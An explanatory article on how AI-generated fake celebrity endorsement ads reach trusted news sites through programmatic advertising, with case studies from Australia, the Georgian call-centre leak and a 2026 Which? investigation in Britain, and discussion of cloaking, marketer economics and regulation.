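# AI-generated celebrity endorsement scams in the advertising on trusted news sites

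## How automated advertising puts a fake endorsement on a news page

In AI-generated celebrity endorsement scams, criminals use AI to make or alter an image, voice, video or quotation so that a well-known person appears to recommend an investment or a cure they never recommended. The criminals then pay to show this synthetic endorsement to the public. These ads are best known from social media, but they also run beside articles on established news sites. They get there through programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of ad space, often by an auction held while the page loads.

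In *How scammers use ads to target you on trusted websites*, published in February 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? describes a fairly typical scam ad on Yahoo's website. The vaguely titled ad led to a copy of a BBC news page. According to the fake article, the Bank of England was suing Martin Lewis, a financial journalist whom many Britons trust on money, for telling viewers about a crypto-trading platform on live television. The story serves as an endorsement because it implies that Lewis is in trouble for telling the public about something good. A further link led to the platform, which asked for personal details, and Which? expected a stream of calls and emails to follow. Which? does not say what software produced the page. This is often unknown in such cases, because a made-up quotation looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote it.

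Yahoo had not vetted the advertiser. It told Which? that it leaves those checks to its partner Taboola, though it also uses companies that try to block malicious ads in real time. Taboola, like Outbrain, sells native recommendation ads, the paid links styled like headlines that sit under or beside articles. Which?'s *Scams, fake news and rip-offs lurking in sponsored ads* describes the basic arrangement, in which the network pays the news site for a block of space and resells it to advertisers, and the outlet does not choose what goes in it. So the fraudster paid Taboola for the Lewis ad, and Taboola paid Yahoo for the space. Taboola could see the account, headline and link the advertiser submitted, and could have refused any of them. Yahoo could complain once the ad was up, and it investigated and removed the ad after Which? reported it.

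### From an account to a page

Other ads take a longer route to the same page, through open display advertising. Independent sites such as newspapers sell this advertising through a chain of intermediaries, companies that handle the ad or the payment for it between advertiser and publisher. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described the chain in detail in *Appendix M* to its 2020 study of digital advertising. A campaign by a group that specialises in fake celebrity endorsements helps illustrate it. Confiant, which sells ad security to publishers and platforms, has tracked the group since 2019 and calls it FizzCore. According to Confiant's *FizzCore Strikes Again On Eve of U.S. Elections* (2024), the group pushed such ads onto high-traffic German publishers on the eve of the American election of November 2024.

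The fraudster first needs an account with someone who can buy ad space. Large advertisers usually buy through a media agency, so one way in is to pose as one. Which?'s *Fraud in the Open Display Advertising Market*, a study by the consultancy Beruku, recounts how a group called Zirconium set up 28 fake agencies in 2017. Twenty got into the advertising system, while the other eight stayed dormant and gathered social media followers and a company history. When a platform banned one agency, between one and three new ones appeared. Zirconium used forced redirects, which are ads that send the browser to another site without a click, but a celebrity scam needs the same kind of access. The company that provides the account is best placed to see the customer's name, documents and means of payment, and can turn the customer away before any ad exists. Advertiser verification, which checks who an advertiser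 is and sometimes whether it holds a licence, belongs at this stage.

The account gives access to a demand-side platform, the system through which advertisers bid for ad space. The platform earns fees from the advertiser's spending. It can see the campaign's settings, the ad and the landing page (the page that opens on a click), and it can reject the ad or close the account. But it may not see the real ad or page, because many of these groups use cloaking, which means they show reviewers a harmless version and intended victims the fraudulent one. Confiant traced the German campaign to DV360, Google's demand-side platform for large buyers. Confiant detected the first ads at 2:45 in the morning, New York time. Google was able to stop the whole campaign from the buying end, and had contained it by about 4:10. In that time, FizzCore's ads had grown to 5% of all the impressions (individual showings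 of an ad to one person) that Confiant was monitoring worldwide, and 20% of those in the affected area.

Next comes the auction. When a reader opens a page on a news site, the CMA's account runs as follows:

1. The page sends requests to several supply-side platforms, the systems through which publishers offer their space. Each of these asks several demand-side platforms for bids.
2. Each demand-side platform weighs the opportunity against its customers' campaigns, using data about the page and often about the reader, and sends back bids.
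3. The supply-side platforms rank the bids by price, and by any priorities the publisher has set, and forward the winners.
4. The publisher's ad server, the software that manages its space, compares those bids with any deals the publisher has made directly, and picks the ad.

None of those four steps includes a check on whether the ad is true. Separate filters can screen ads, but the ranking is based on price and priority. By 2020 most of these auctions had become first-price auctions, in which the winner pays what it bid, so a buyer who can profitably pay more will tend to win.

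A scammer can pay much more for ad space. Confiant's *Fake Celebrity-Endorsed Bitcoin Scam Abuses Ad Tech to Net $1M* estimates what FizzCore earned in Germany on one day, January 14, 2020. FizzCore was then working as an affiliate, a marketer who earns a commission for each victim delivered to the investment fraud's operators. The commission was typically $600, out of an average loss of $3,000. Confiant estimated 14.37 million impressions and assumed that 1.5% of them led to a click and that 1% of those who clicked became victims. That gives about 2,156 victims and $1.29 million in commission, or $90 per thousand impressions. An ordinary banner gets clicks from at most about 0.1% of impressions, which would bring in only $6 per thousand at the same commission. On these figures, the shocking celebrity picture let FizzCore bid up to about fifteen times as much without losing money. Confiant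 calls its figures back-of-the-envelope, and its "net profit" of over a million dollars does not subtract what FizzCore paid intermediaries and news sites for the space.

The supply-side platform takes its fee from the sale. It has no contract with the advertiser, but it sees the bid and the ad that comes with it, and it can filter ads or cut off buyers who keep sending bad ones. Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026) compares 13 supply-side platforms over more than a trillion impressions in 2025. The worst had a rate of security violations 300 times that of the best. Confiant attributes the gap to platforms' choices about how hard to filter and how quickly to act, since the same campaigns ran across all the major platforms. Confiant sells such filtering, and the violations it counts include malware and forced redirects as well as fake endorsements. Even so, a 300-fold difference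 suggests that platforms in the middle of the chain can reduce the number of bad ads they pass on.

The publisher gets the rest of the money. It can block advertisers and whole categories of ad, but it relies on the platforms to apply those blocks, and Confiant found that some excluded ads still got through. The publisher can also leave the open auction. In a private marketplace it decides which advertisers may bid, and in a guaranteed deal it agrees terms with a single buyer in advance. Publishers told the CMA that they value this control, but someone has to set up each arrangement by hand, which suits well-known titles whose ad space is in demand. A small news site is usually better off financially in the open auction, which has many buyers and fills every slot, including those shown to readers abroad. From about 2015, many publishers widened their pool of buyers by adopting header bidding,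 which lets all their supply-side platforms compete at once instead of in turn. Prices rose, but the number of paths by which an ad can reach the page also grew, and Confiant says that exposure to bad ads increases with each added partner.

Finally, the reader sees the ad and can report it. If the campaign is cloaked, the reader may be the only person besides the fraudster who sees the real landing page.

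According to Confiant, no single participant sees an ad's entire path. Google comes closest, because it runs buying tools for advertisers, an exchange where the auctions take place and the ad server that many publishers use. SCL's *CMA objects to Google's ad tech practices* describes the regulator's concern about Google's power in three key parts of the chain. In April 2025 an American federal court held that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, according to a court document from the US Department of Justice. The government wanted Google to sell part of the business. Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) reports that the judge declined to order a sale in September 2026 and said Google would instead have to change its conduct, in ways she had yet to specify. Although the case was about competition rather than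 scams, it means Google will continue to handle several consecutive steps, with a wider view of buyer, bid and page than its rivals have.

### Whom the checks protect

The advertising industry spends heavily on fighting fraud, but most of that effort goes to protecting advertisers rather than the people who see ads. Beruku calls the cheating of advertisers industry fraud and distinguishes it from scam advertisements, in which the advertiser is the criminal and takes money or personal data from real viewers. In industry fraud, someone fakes the audience. For example, click farms generate false clicks so that a company pays for attention it never got.

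The distinction matters because a tool built to detect one problem can miss the other. A fake endorsement that a real pensioner sees in full on a real newspaper's site counts as a valid impression under the industry's fraud standards. Beruku found that most anti-fraud products check whether impressions are valid, since advertisers are the ones who buy these products. One provider that does focus on consumers told Beruku that its competitors watch the flow of impressions more closely than the content of the ads. Beruku also concluded that companies in the middle of the chain face no consequence for passing on a harmful ad, and are paid when they do. Its evidence was a literature review, some monitoring of criminal forums and only seven interviews, around 2022, so "no consequence" may be too strong as a general statement. The point about payment follows from how the auction works and does not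 depend on the interviews.

### The same scam on a platform's own pages

On Facebook or YouTube the chain mostly disappears, because one company opens the advertiser's account, reviews the ad, runs the auction, owns the page and keeps the revenue. A 2020 OECD paper divides display advertising into the open display market and platforms that sell space on their own pages directly, through self-service tools. The CMA calls these platforms "walled gardens", the industry's term. Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* describes ads on Facebook, found within minutes of looking, that linked to an invented BBC story. The deception is nearly identical to the one on Yahoo, but here the fraudster was clearly Facebook's customer.

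A native recommendation network such as Taboola deals with the advertiser and places the ad, much as Facebook does, but the ad appears on another company's page. A law that puts duties on "platforms" can therefore cover Facebook but not Taboola or the newspaper. Britain's Online Safety Act does roughly this. As the consumer group Which? points out, its provisions on scam ads concentrate on the largest social media platforms and search engines and leave out news sites and apps.

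### Borrowed trust

The Lewis ad drew on trust in the site that carried it, the person it used and the news brand copied on its landing page. The site's reputation helps the ad before the click. According to Which?, readers assume that a well-known website would have done its due diligence on any company it lets advertise. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about advertorials, ads written to resemble articles, and treats the ad on the news site separately from the page behind it. A native ad blends in with the headlines around it, and the landing page then imitates journalism again, on a server the news site does not control. The copied masthead reassures readers there, after they have left the real outlet, perhaps without noticing.

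A scam ad can work without a famous face. In October 2026, *Why are The Times and Sky News reporting on scam ads* (Manning, 2026) described an ad that had appeared in *The Times* on September 22. The people pictured in it did not exist. It linked to a fake *Guardian* article about an invented BBC interview by Laura Kuenssberg, a real presenter, and the article led to a crypto scam. The ad itself relied only on the reputation of *The Times*. Real names appeared only after the click, so software that scans ads for famous faces would have found none.

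Fake articles that copy a news brand can also spread outside news sites. Full Fact's *No, a BBC episode wasn't taken down following a clash* describes another fake *Guardian* article, which spread on social media and was about an invented quarrel between Kuenssberg and the businessman Jim Ratcliffe. Like the article behind the *Times* ad, it promoted a crypto-trading platform.

Some scams rely on a famous person alone. Singh's *Beware of scammers impersonating investment personalities, financial gurus* (2026) reports that police in Singapore warned in October 2026 about Facebook ads that impersonate well-known investors and draw people into WhatsApp chats. Other scams pair the celebrity with a brand that isn't a news outlet. CyberSec24's *Fake App Store Pages Push Celebrity Casino Scams* (2026) describes a social media campaign that used AI-generated images of the YouTuber MrBeast, the boxer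 Jake Paul and the singer Post Malone. The ads led to imitation app-store pages, part of a network of more than 36,000 web pages. An ad may also rely only on the site that carries it. Which? found an eye-test ad on the *Daily Mail*'s website that used no celebrity or copied newspaper and set off a barrage of false virus warnings.

These combinations make the evidence hard to add up, because counts of celebrity deepfakes include many ads that never ran on a news site, and counts of bad ads on news sites include many that don't feature a celebrity.

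### What AI changed

Nearly every part of this was in place before generative AI. In November 2019, *Beware this 'celebrity' bitcoin scam* (Lipson, 2019) described fake celebrity endorsements for cryptocurrency on trusted websites, with reported losses of up to £200,000. *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime, found a London company using the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford to steer people to investment brokers, some of which had been the subject of official warnings. *That celebrity endorsed bitcoin ad is probably a scam*, from the Australian financial regulator ASIC, listed local victims of the same trick, including the broadcaster Waleed Aly, and noted that the scammers also misused the names of news sites and government agencies. FizzCore's early ads showed photoshopped pictures of apparently injured celebrities.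 These endorsements were fake but not synthetic, because they were made without AI.

AI has made fake video endorsements cheap to produce. *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, analyzes dozens of campaigns. Most used genuine footage of someone like Elon Musk, with an AI-generated voice added and the lips altered to match. Criminals were selling such videos for between $60 and $500. Before that, Unit 42 notes, a scammer who wanted a persuasive video might have had to hire actors to play satisfied investors. The number of active web domains hosting the videos Unit 42 tracked rose from 7 in July 2023 to 175 in June 2024. These figures come from websites promoted largely through social media, so they show what the videos cost and how quickly they spread, but provide little evidence about news sites in particular.

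Localisation, the other change people usually mention, is less new than it may seem. Unit 42 found campaigns in seven languages, most of them aimed at a single country and fronted by someone well known there, such as the president of Mexico, the prime minister of Italy or a Kazakh newsreader. Which?'s *We exposed a global AI scam* traced 25 deepfake ads to 24 websites, most of which copied news outlets, including the BBC, CNN, Germany's DW and Ecuador's *El Universo*. Confiant's 2025 data showed investment scams using the same machinery in different countries but changing the story, with pension reform for German readers and retirement schemes for Italians. FizzCore was already localising its ads in 2019, using Boris Becker and the broadcaster ARD's logo for Germans and Paul McCartney for the British, but it needed people to do the work. A cloned voice that speaks fluent Czech removes some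 of that labour, so the operator can try more countries before learning which are profitable.

Confiant concludes that the threat is old and that what changed is the production cost, but it publishes no before-and-after prices. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) also says that scams are not new, and that impersonation by AI "adds a new means". One of its examples is another piece of AI-generated content about Martin Lewis, in which he is under arrest for recommending a trading platform called Swiftgate Montark. Making such content doesn't require specialist tools. The picture of Kuenssberg and Ratcliffe arguing carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks images made with Google's AI.

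A lower price probably matters most to people whose ads keep getting banned. Zirconium's operators needed a new agency ready each time a platform banned one. They still need an account today, but the face, voice and article that go with it are now cheap by comparison.

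## Australia 2020 and Georgia 2025: from the ad to the lost savings

In December 2020, Guardian Australia published an investigation into fake bitcoin ads that had been running on news sites since at least 2018. The ads showed well-known Australians, including the actor Chris Hemsworth, the entrepreneur Dick Smith and the mining magnate Andrew Forrest, without their permission. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Scam Using Unauthorized Celebrity Images in Ads Traced to Moscow* (2021), the reporters traced the scam to five names and addresses in Moscow used to register hundreds of websites. The group had taken out "millions" of Google ads, and tens of thousands of Australians reportedly fell for them during the pandemic.

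People who clicked on one of the ads saw a page about a supposed cryptocurrency scheme, where they were asked for a phone number and a first investment of around $250. Callers then pressed the victims to put in larger sums, which the victims could not get back.

The link to Moscow is weaker than it may sound, because a domain registration records whatever name the buyer gave, which may be false or stolen. The repeated names are good evidence that one group controlled the sites, but they don't reliably show who was in it.

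The people who buy the ads may also be separate from the people who take the savings. Australian officials had warned about "Bitcoin Evolution", "Bitcoin Revolution" and "Bitcoin Trader", which posed as automated trading programs, but OCCRP reported that these sites passed their visitors on to brokers. Some of the brokers were licensed. Britain's financial regulator banned four Cyprus-licensed firms, at least two of which had used fake celebrity endorsements to find customers in this way.

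Marketers could find this work through public listings. For *Partnërka in Crime*, Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues collected nearly 450,000 deceptive offers from websites where marketers look for products to promote. One offer, first recorded in May 2020, paid $560 for each Australian customer brought to something called "QuantumAi". So the names in Moscow could belong to marketers working for someone else's fraud, though nothing published about the case shows whether they do.

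The Australian financial regulator, ASIC, told the Guardian that scammers outside the country were hard to trace and that it might look at whether digital platforms were doing enough, an issue that Australian law later addressed. The money is also hard to recover because, as ASIC has warned, a payment into an Australian account often moves offshore within minutes. In 2025 ASIC reported a 25% jump in fake celebrity finance endorsements, and scammers were still using Forrest's picture.

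### How cloaking works

Guardian Australia found the scheme was so large that Google struggled to block it. Cloaking makes ads harder to block, because the people who could block them often never see them.

Cloaking is possible because a server can put together a different version of a web page for each visitor. Honest companies use this to show prices in the visitor's own currency. A fraudster can use it to show the harmless page to reviewers and to people in countries the scam isn't aimed at. The ad itself can change in the same way between the review and its appearance on a news site.

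Google's guidance for publishers describes ads that do this and mentions "celebrity imposter" content as typical of them. A publisher can look through the ads on its site in Ad Review Center, but the tool relies on the data Google's systems have on each ad, which comes from the harmless version. A newspaper's advertising manager who receives an angry email about a fake Dick Smith story may therefore search for the ad there and find nothing.

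A publisher can normally block an ad by entering the address of its landing page, but Google warns that this doesn't work when the address is cloaked, because Google's systems have a different one on file. Even a block that works only stops ads leading to one address, and the operation in the Guardian's investigation had hundreds. The fraudster also keeps the advertising account and can use it to advertise another site.

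Google asks publishers to report cloaked ads instead. The publisher has to send a screenshot of the ad live on the page, along with its click string, a long address that helps Google trace the ad. The screenshot must be a PNG file, because formats such as JPG discard some detail and can destroy watermarks that also help identify the source. This approach is sensible because it leads back to the buyer, and Google's quick containment of FizzCore's election-eve campaign in Germany showed how much Google can stop once it identifies the buyer. But someone has to catch the ad while it is on the screen and know what to save, and most readers have never heard of a click string.

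Even the celebrity pictured in a scam ad may be unable to find it. Stocks, Mannering and colleagues (2025), in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, interviewed Ben Fogle, a British television presenter whose name and face appeared in fake articles about cryptocurrency. Parents at his children's school had seen them, and his mother had believed them. Fogle asked a legal team to trace the ads, but the team couldn't find any of the ones people had described. Fogle attributes this to targeting, which determines who receives an ad. Cloaking also hides ads from outsiders, but does so by changing which version a person receives. The lawyers did find copies of the articles on Medium, a publishing platform, which removed them. Facebook also took articles down after a legal letter, but they soon reappeared.

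A publisher that can't pick out the bad ads can stop accepting all ads from the supply-side platform or exchange they come through. This works against cloaked ads because nobody has to recognise them. However, the publisher also loses the honest ads from that source, and the income from them. The fraudster keeps the account and can go on advertising on every other site that the exchange serves, or come back through another of the publisher's partners.

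### A call centre in Tbilisi

The Australian investigation mostly followed the ads, while an investigation published in March 2025 used records from the call centres that took the victims' money. Swedish Television had obtained 1.9 terabytes of files from two groups of call centres and shared them with OCCRP and some 30 other media partners. European Press Prize's *Scam empire* contains the main report. One group worked from Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, through a company called A.K. Group. According to its own accounts, it took $35.3 million from more than 6,179 people between May 2022 and February 2025. The other group had offices in Israel and several European countries, and took $240 million from over 26,000 people in four years. The reporters found no evidence that the same people controlled both.

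The evidence is unusually strong for this kind of crime because it includes the scammers' own accounts and over 20,000 hours of recorded calls. Reporters also contacted 182 of the people in the files, and 166 said they had been scammed.

One of the Georgian group's victims was Annika Gustafson, a retired Swedish journalist in her late 60s who needed money for dental work. In October 2023 she saw a Facebook ad that looked like a news story and claimed that a famous television host had found a way to earn money while she slept. Gustafson suspected a hoax at first, but the story seemed to say that a serious journalist at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* had checked the scheme. She typed her contact details into the page.

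Like FizzCore, the company behind that form was an affiliate marketer. It collected people's details and passed them to the call centre. According to the leaked records, a firm called Oray Ads supplied Gustafson's name. The call centre pays the marketer only if the person makes a deposit, so the marketer bears the cost of ads that don't lead to a deposit.

A man calling himself Lucas Hoffman then phoned and persuaded her to pay about $250 to join a trading platform called Golden Currencies. He worked on the call centre's "conversion team", mostly new recruits whose job was to get a first payment and hand the person on. Software feeds the details from the form straight into the call centre's database, and victims often hear from an agent within minutes, according to an OCCRP guide to the companies behind the scams, reposted by mediastreet.ie.

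The retention team, the group's most skilled sellers, caused the larger losses. Gustafson's new adviser called himself Anthony Adams and said he was based in Britain. He told her she had already made $19. He got her to install AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely, which let him watch her screen and guide her through the fake platform. In January he asked for $2,500 for a supposedly risk-free investment in Tesla. Three days later the platform showed $6,288. None of her money had gone into Tesla, whose share price was falling at the time.

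The invented profit made Adams's next proposal, a much bigger investment in bitcoin, easier to believe. When Gustafson said she didn't have the money, he applied for loans on her behalf until a lender agreed to about €9,000. Wise, an online payments company, blocked the transfer. Adams then sent her to a cryptocurrency exchange and coached her to tell the bank that nobody had helped her. When she tried to withdraw the €74,000 she thought she had, she received an official-looking notice about suspected money laundering and a demand for another payment. Within five months of the ad, she had lost all her savings and was in debt.

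By the time a bank saw the payment, its customer had spent weeks talking to a man she trusted, who had warned her that banks call such investments scams to frighten people. Qurium's *The Milking* reports that many victims of these call centres stay in contact with their agents for six months or more. The ad is a much earlier and fairly simple place to intervene.

Another victim, whom Stocks and colleagues call Mark, said it all started when he watched a video of Ben Fogle trading, apparently a deepfake. He told OCCRP that he had seen promotions for the scheme in his Google News feed. Mark hoped to turn an inheritance from his grandfather into a deposit on a house, and lost at least £25,000 to a platform called FX Admirals. His calls were among the leaked recordings, which Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* says the Georgian group's agents made.

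Mark's case is weaker evidence about news sites than it first appears, because Google News gathers stories from many publishers and it isn't clear whether he saw a paid ad there or a fake article among the real ones. Fogle's lawyers never found the video, so the account relies on Mark's memory.

There is other evidence that the marketers used news pages. Qurium's *The Hunt*, a technical study of how the Israeli and European group found its victims, lists Microsoft's news portal, MSN, among the places where marketers bought ads, along with Facebook, Instagram and X. The guide reposted by mediastreet.ie names Taboola, Meta and Google among the companies that carried ads for the two operations. Neither source gives the number of victims who came from each platform, but social media probably accounted for more than news pages did. Which?'s *Scam Empire* cites British bank data in which more than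 half of the bank transfer scams recorded in 2023 began on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, although that figure includes scams that involve no celebrity or investment.

### What a victim is worth

The leak and the study by Le Pochat and colleagues both record what marketers earn. Most of the prices in the study were public because the operators were trying to attract marketers.

| What the marketer delivers | Payment | Source |
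|---|---|---|
| A Canadian who makes a first deposit | $1,350 | Qurium (2025) |
| A Spaniard who makes a first deposit | $1,250 | Qurium |
| A customer for a "Bitcoin" offer (median) | $582.50 | Le Pochat and colleagues |
| A customer for a "casino" offer (median) | $87.50 | Le Pochat and colleagues |
| A customer for a "keto" diet offer (median) | $80 | Le Pochat and colleagues |
| The details of someone who wants a loan (median) | $11 | Le Pochat and colleagues |
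| Any deceptive offer (median) | $2.60 | Le Pochat and colleagues |

Paying $1,000 or more for someone who has deposited $250 makes sense only because the call centre expects to take much more than the first deposit. Qurium puts the expected average at $14,000 or more per victim. The leaked totals suggest a lower average, since dividing $240 million by 26,000 people gives about $9,000 each for the Israeli and European group, and the same calculation for the Georgian group gives about $5,700. At $9,000 per victim, a $1,000 payment is 11% of the takings, which fits well with Qurium's separate estimate, based on the group's transactions, that at least 10% of the stolen money went to marketers.

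The call centre's other big outside cost is moving the money. According to OCCRP's guide, payment firms that handled victims' funds charged between 10% and 17%. If they handled all $9,000, their fees would be $900 to $1,530. After both costs, the group would have roughly $6,500 to $7,100 per victim for staff, offices and profit.

To compare this with an ordinary advertiser, it helps to work out the value of a contact, since most people who fill in the form never pay anything. Qurium found that about 7% do, or one in 14. At $1,000 to $1,350 per depositor, each set of contact details is therefore worth about $70 to $95 to the marketer. The most the marketer can afford to pay for an impression is:

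share of viewers who click × share of those who leave their details × value of a contact

Suppose, for illustration, that one viewer in a thousand clicks and one in twenty of those who click leaves their details. If a contact is worth $70, a thousand impressions are worth $3.50 to the scam's marketer. At the same rates, a marketer who earns $11 for the details of someone looking for a loan could pay only 55 cents. The scam's marketer can bid more than six times as much, but in a first-price auction needs to bid only slightly more than everyone else. This advantage comes entirely from the payment per contact, whereas the fifteenfold advantage in the earlier estimate for FizzCore's ads in Germany came from the number of people who clicked.

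The comparison is limited because the loan offers are not a representative sample of honest advertising. Le Pochat and colleagues removed reputable brands from their data, and many of the remaining loans were payday loans with very high interest. A bank or a carmaker may also be willing to pay hundreds of dollars for a new customer, and could outbid the scammer in some auctions. But a fake broker keeps the whole deposit, while a real one keeps only a fee on what its customers invest, so the fake one can nearly always afford to bid more for similar customers.

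These margins also make it unlikely that higher ad prices would drive the scammers away. If the Israeli and European group had to pay marketers twice as much, it would still keep more than $5,000 per victim before its own running costs. Martin Lewis, who sued Facebook over scam ads that used his name, told OCCRP that the problem will continue until publishing such ads costs social media firms more than they earn from them. The figures support penalising those firms, since a company that earns a few dollars per thousand impressions could absorb a penalty much less easily than a call centre that takes thousands from each victim.

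OCCRP's *Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia* (2025) reports that one of the two operations paid marketers at least $10.3 million in the first seven months of 2023 and at least $7.3 million in the same months of 2024. The records are incomplete, so the drop may not be real. Financial Mirror's *Cyprus call centre served as hub in fraud ring* describes a marketer who received at least €1,000 for the details of a Spanish architect who had responded to a fake clip of the television host Pablo Motos. The architect lost €400,000 within a month.

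### Names that can be thrown away

The operation's brand names are as disposable as its domains. Qurium says the marketers advertised generic names such as "Bitcoin Billionaire" and "Quantum AI", the latter almost identical to the name in the Australian offer of 2020. Victims deposited their money on a platform with a different name, which the public ads never mentioned. Qurium counted 40 such platforms in the Israeli and European group. Farran and Lozovsky (2025), in *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network*, later put the number at 81, all serving one operation.

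This arrangement weakens official warnings. A regulator hears from victims about the platform that took their money and adds the platform's name to a warning list. But a reader who has just seen an ad for Quantum AI would have no reason to search for that platform. A website that checked its ads against the list wouldn't find a match either, because the ad uses the name Quantum AI.

Software called GetLinked connected the two sides. It listed the available offers for marketers, with the country and price of each, and recorded who had brought in each victim. The man behind it told Qurium that he had no obligation to know how customers used it, and that the social media platforms should be responsible for the ads.

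Sources disagree on whether the marketers knew whom they were working for. The main OCCRP report says there is no evidence that they did, though it lists several warning signs, including fake endorsements, unlicensed platforms and very high pay. Qurium argues that they must have known, citing the high pay, payments in cryptocurrency, the impersonation of celebrities and the use of cloaking. High pay proves little by itself, since Le Pochat and colleagues found that hundreds of dollars was normal for bitcoin offers. Cloaking is much harder to explain innocently, because a marketer who shows reviewers a different page knows that the real one would fail the review, even if it knows nothing about the call centre.

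### Charges, and a new office

Georgian prosecutors opened a fraud and money laundering case within days of the publication in March 2025. They seized property belonging to more than five of A.K. Group's agents, according to iFact's *The Return of the Scammers*, and OC Media reported that the seizures covered managers too. Staff left the office and deleted their social media accounts. But about six weeks after the first reports, iFact and its partners reported that agents were still defrauding people.

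By the summer of 2026 prosecutors had charged 11 people, and a court had frozen the assets and company shares of the alleged organisers and employees. But the business may have continued. JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres* (2026) reports that journalists from Monitor, a Georgian investigative outlet, watched another office in Tbilisi for six months. They say they saw several of the same agents and security guards there, as well as the group's registered owner. Monitor reported this to prosecutors on July 1, 2026, and the office closed after Monitor announced that it was about to publish. Prosecutors have not said whether they investigated the information. They told Monitor that the outcome of the case depends largely on evidence from abroad, and that they had asked Germany to help identify victims.

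The call centres may have lasted so long partly because officials protected them. In December 2025 prosecutors arrested Grigol Liluashvili, a former head of Georgia's State Security Service, whom they accuse of protecting call centres in return for bribes. OCCRP's *Protected Fraud* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court sentenced one of his relatives to 12 years in prison for passing on monthly payments from fraudulent call centres. The trial was closed to the public. In another case, OC Media reported fraud and money laundering charges against ten people whom prosecutors link to a former Prosecutor General. Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia* (2026) calls this "selective justice" and says that the government had for years denied any connection to the call centres.

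Police elsewhere have pursued the marketers. In late October 2025, raids in Cyprus, Germany and Spain led to nine arrests over a network that had laundered more than €700 million, according to Digital Watch's *€700 million crypto fraud network spanning Europe broken up*. A second round in November, with searches in Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany and Israel, targeted companies behind ads that used deepfakes of celebrities and imitated news outlets. Albanian Daily News' *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million* notes that such ads collected victims' details "even on reputable platforms". It is not clear whether any of these companies had also worked for the call centres in the leak.

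Marketers are a more promising target than domains because fewer of them matter. Hundreds promoted offers for the Israeli and European group, but Qurium found that 20 to 25 did most of the promotion. Some, including Oray Ads, also supplied the Georgian group. Closing those 20 to 25 companies could therefore cut off most of the first group's new victims and some of the Georgian group's, at least until other marketers took up the same offers.

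## Britain 2026: deepfake ads on news services and who was meant to check them

In the Which? podcast *The trusted news websites showing us scam adverts*, the journalist Tali Ramsey describes the investigation that found the fake Martin Lewis story on Yahoo. Ramsey visited the five news sites that British readers visit most, and three to five of the most popular news apps, every day for about a month, looking for outlandish headlines and pictures that seemed AI-generated. Which? then asked the companies involved in three of the ads how the ads had got through.

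Taboola had also placed an ad that Ramsey found in the Google News app. It promised a "ritual" to lower high blood sugar and led to a deepfake video in which Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, and the television doctor Hilary Jones appeared to give an interview to ITV News. The page claimed that metformin, a standard diabetes drug, kills people, and that a lack of potassium causes diabetes. Another link led to the product. The Lewis ad put people's savings at risk, but someone who believed the Branson video might also stop taking a drug they need.

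Outbrain placed the third ad, the eye test on the *Daily Mail*'s website. It opened a page that asked to send notifications, in a box that looked like an ordinary cookie request. Once someone pressed "allow", the false virus warnings began. They used the names of the antivirus companies McAfee and Norton, which both confirmed that the warnings were fake. Which? had to wipe the device it had used. The ad reached a leading news site through the same kind of network as the other two, though it was not a synthetic endorsement.

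Ramsey also found a deepfake video in which Oprah Winfrey and a real doctor appeared to sell a weight-loss product. Which? reached one of the doctors impersonated in the video, who confirmed that it was fake.

The investigation is good evidence that these ads reach some of Britain's biggest news services, but it doesn't show how often. Ramsey was looking for bad ads, Which? doesn't give the total number of ads seen, and another reader would have received different ads. Which? found no fake celebrity investment ads in an earlier check of five news sites, but that check took place on a single afternoon, which may have been too short a time to find any.

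### How the companies replied

Yahoo relies on Taboola to check advertisers. Taboola told Which? that it had investigated and removed both of its ads, and that it requires advertisers to follow a policy prohibiting fraudulent content. That policy relies partly on the advertiser's promise to follow it, and in this case the advertiser was the fraudster. Taboola also reviews ads, but Which? reports no explanation of how these two passed.

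Google pointed to its misrepresentation policy, which forbids advertisers from misleading people or impersonating public figures. That policy applies to people who advertise through Google, and Taboola had placed this ad. Which? doesn't explain how the ad got from Taboola to the Google News app, so it isn't clear whether Google had a chance to review it.

The *Daily Mail* said it removes suspicious ads that get around its systems, and Outbrain did not reply. Ramsey describes the news sites as mostly reactive, because they don't know what the automated system will show each visitor until someone complains. But Ramsey thinks they share the responsibility, since they choose which advertising companies to work with. Yahoo could, for instance, tie its contract with Taboola to the number of scam ads that get through.

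In *Scam ads are a scourge. Here's how to clamp down on them*, Concha (2025) points out that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can act against harmful ads, but often only after people have lost money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, can warn the public about criminals posing as a real firm but can't stop them from buying ads.

In a study for Which?, Beruku found the same misleading ads on the websites of Reuters, Fox News and the *Daily Mail*, and traced them to a company in Lithuania. The company had been the subject of an ASA complaint about a different ad exactly a year earlier. Beruku suggests that the ruling may have had little effect because the company was abroad.

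According to Beruku, companies in the middle of the chain do so little about such ads because they treat the advertiser as their only client and organise their work around producing impressions, which a scam ad produces as well as any other. Beruku also found no compulsory reporting of ads that harm consumers. Without it, publishers struggle to find out which intermediaries carry the most scams, and intermediaries that spend money on better checks struggle to prove that the checks work. Which? published the study as evidence for a government consultation, and Beruku did not have time to evaluate the market thoroughly. Its seven interviews were anonymous, and it recommended further interviews with buying and selling platforms and with victims.

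### Checking who the advertiser is

Google began verifying the identity of political advertisers in 2018. Canfield (2020), in *Increasing transparency through advertiser identity verification*, announced that Google would extend verification to all advertisers, starting in the United States, and expected the work to take a few years. Advertisers would have to submit personal identification, incorporation papers or other proof of who they were and where they operated. Google would then let people see some of this information about the advertiser behind an ad.

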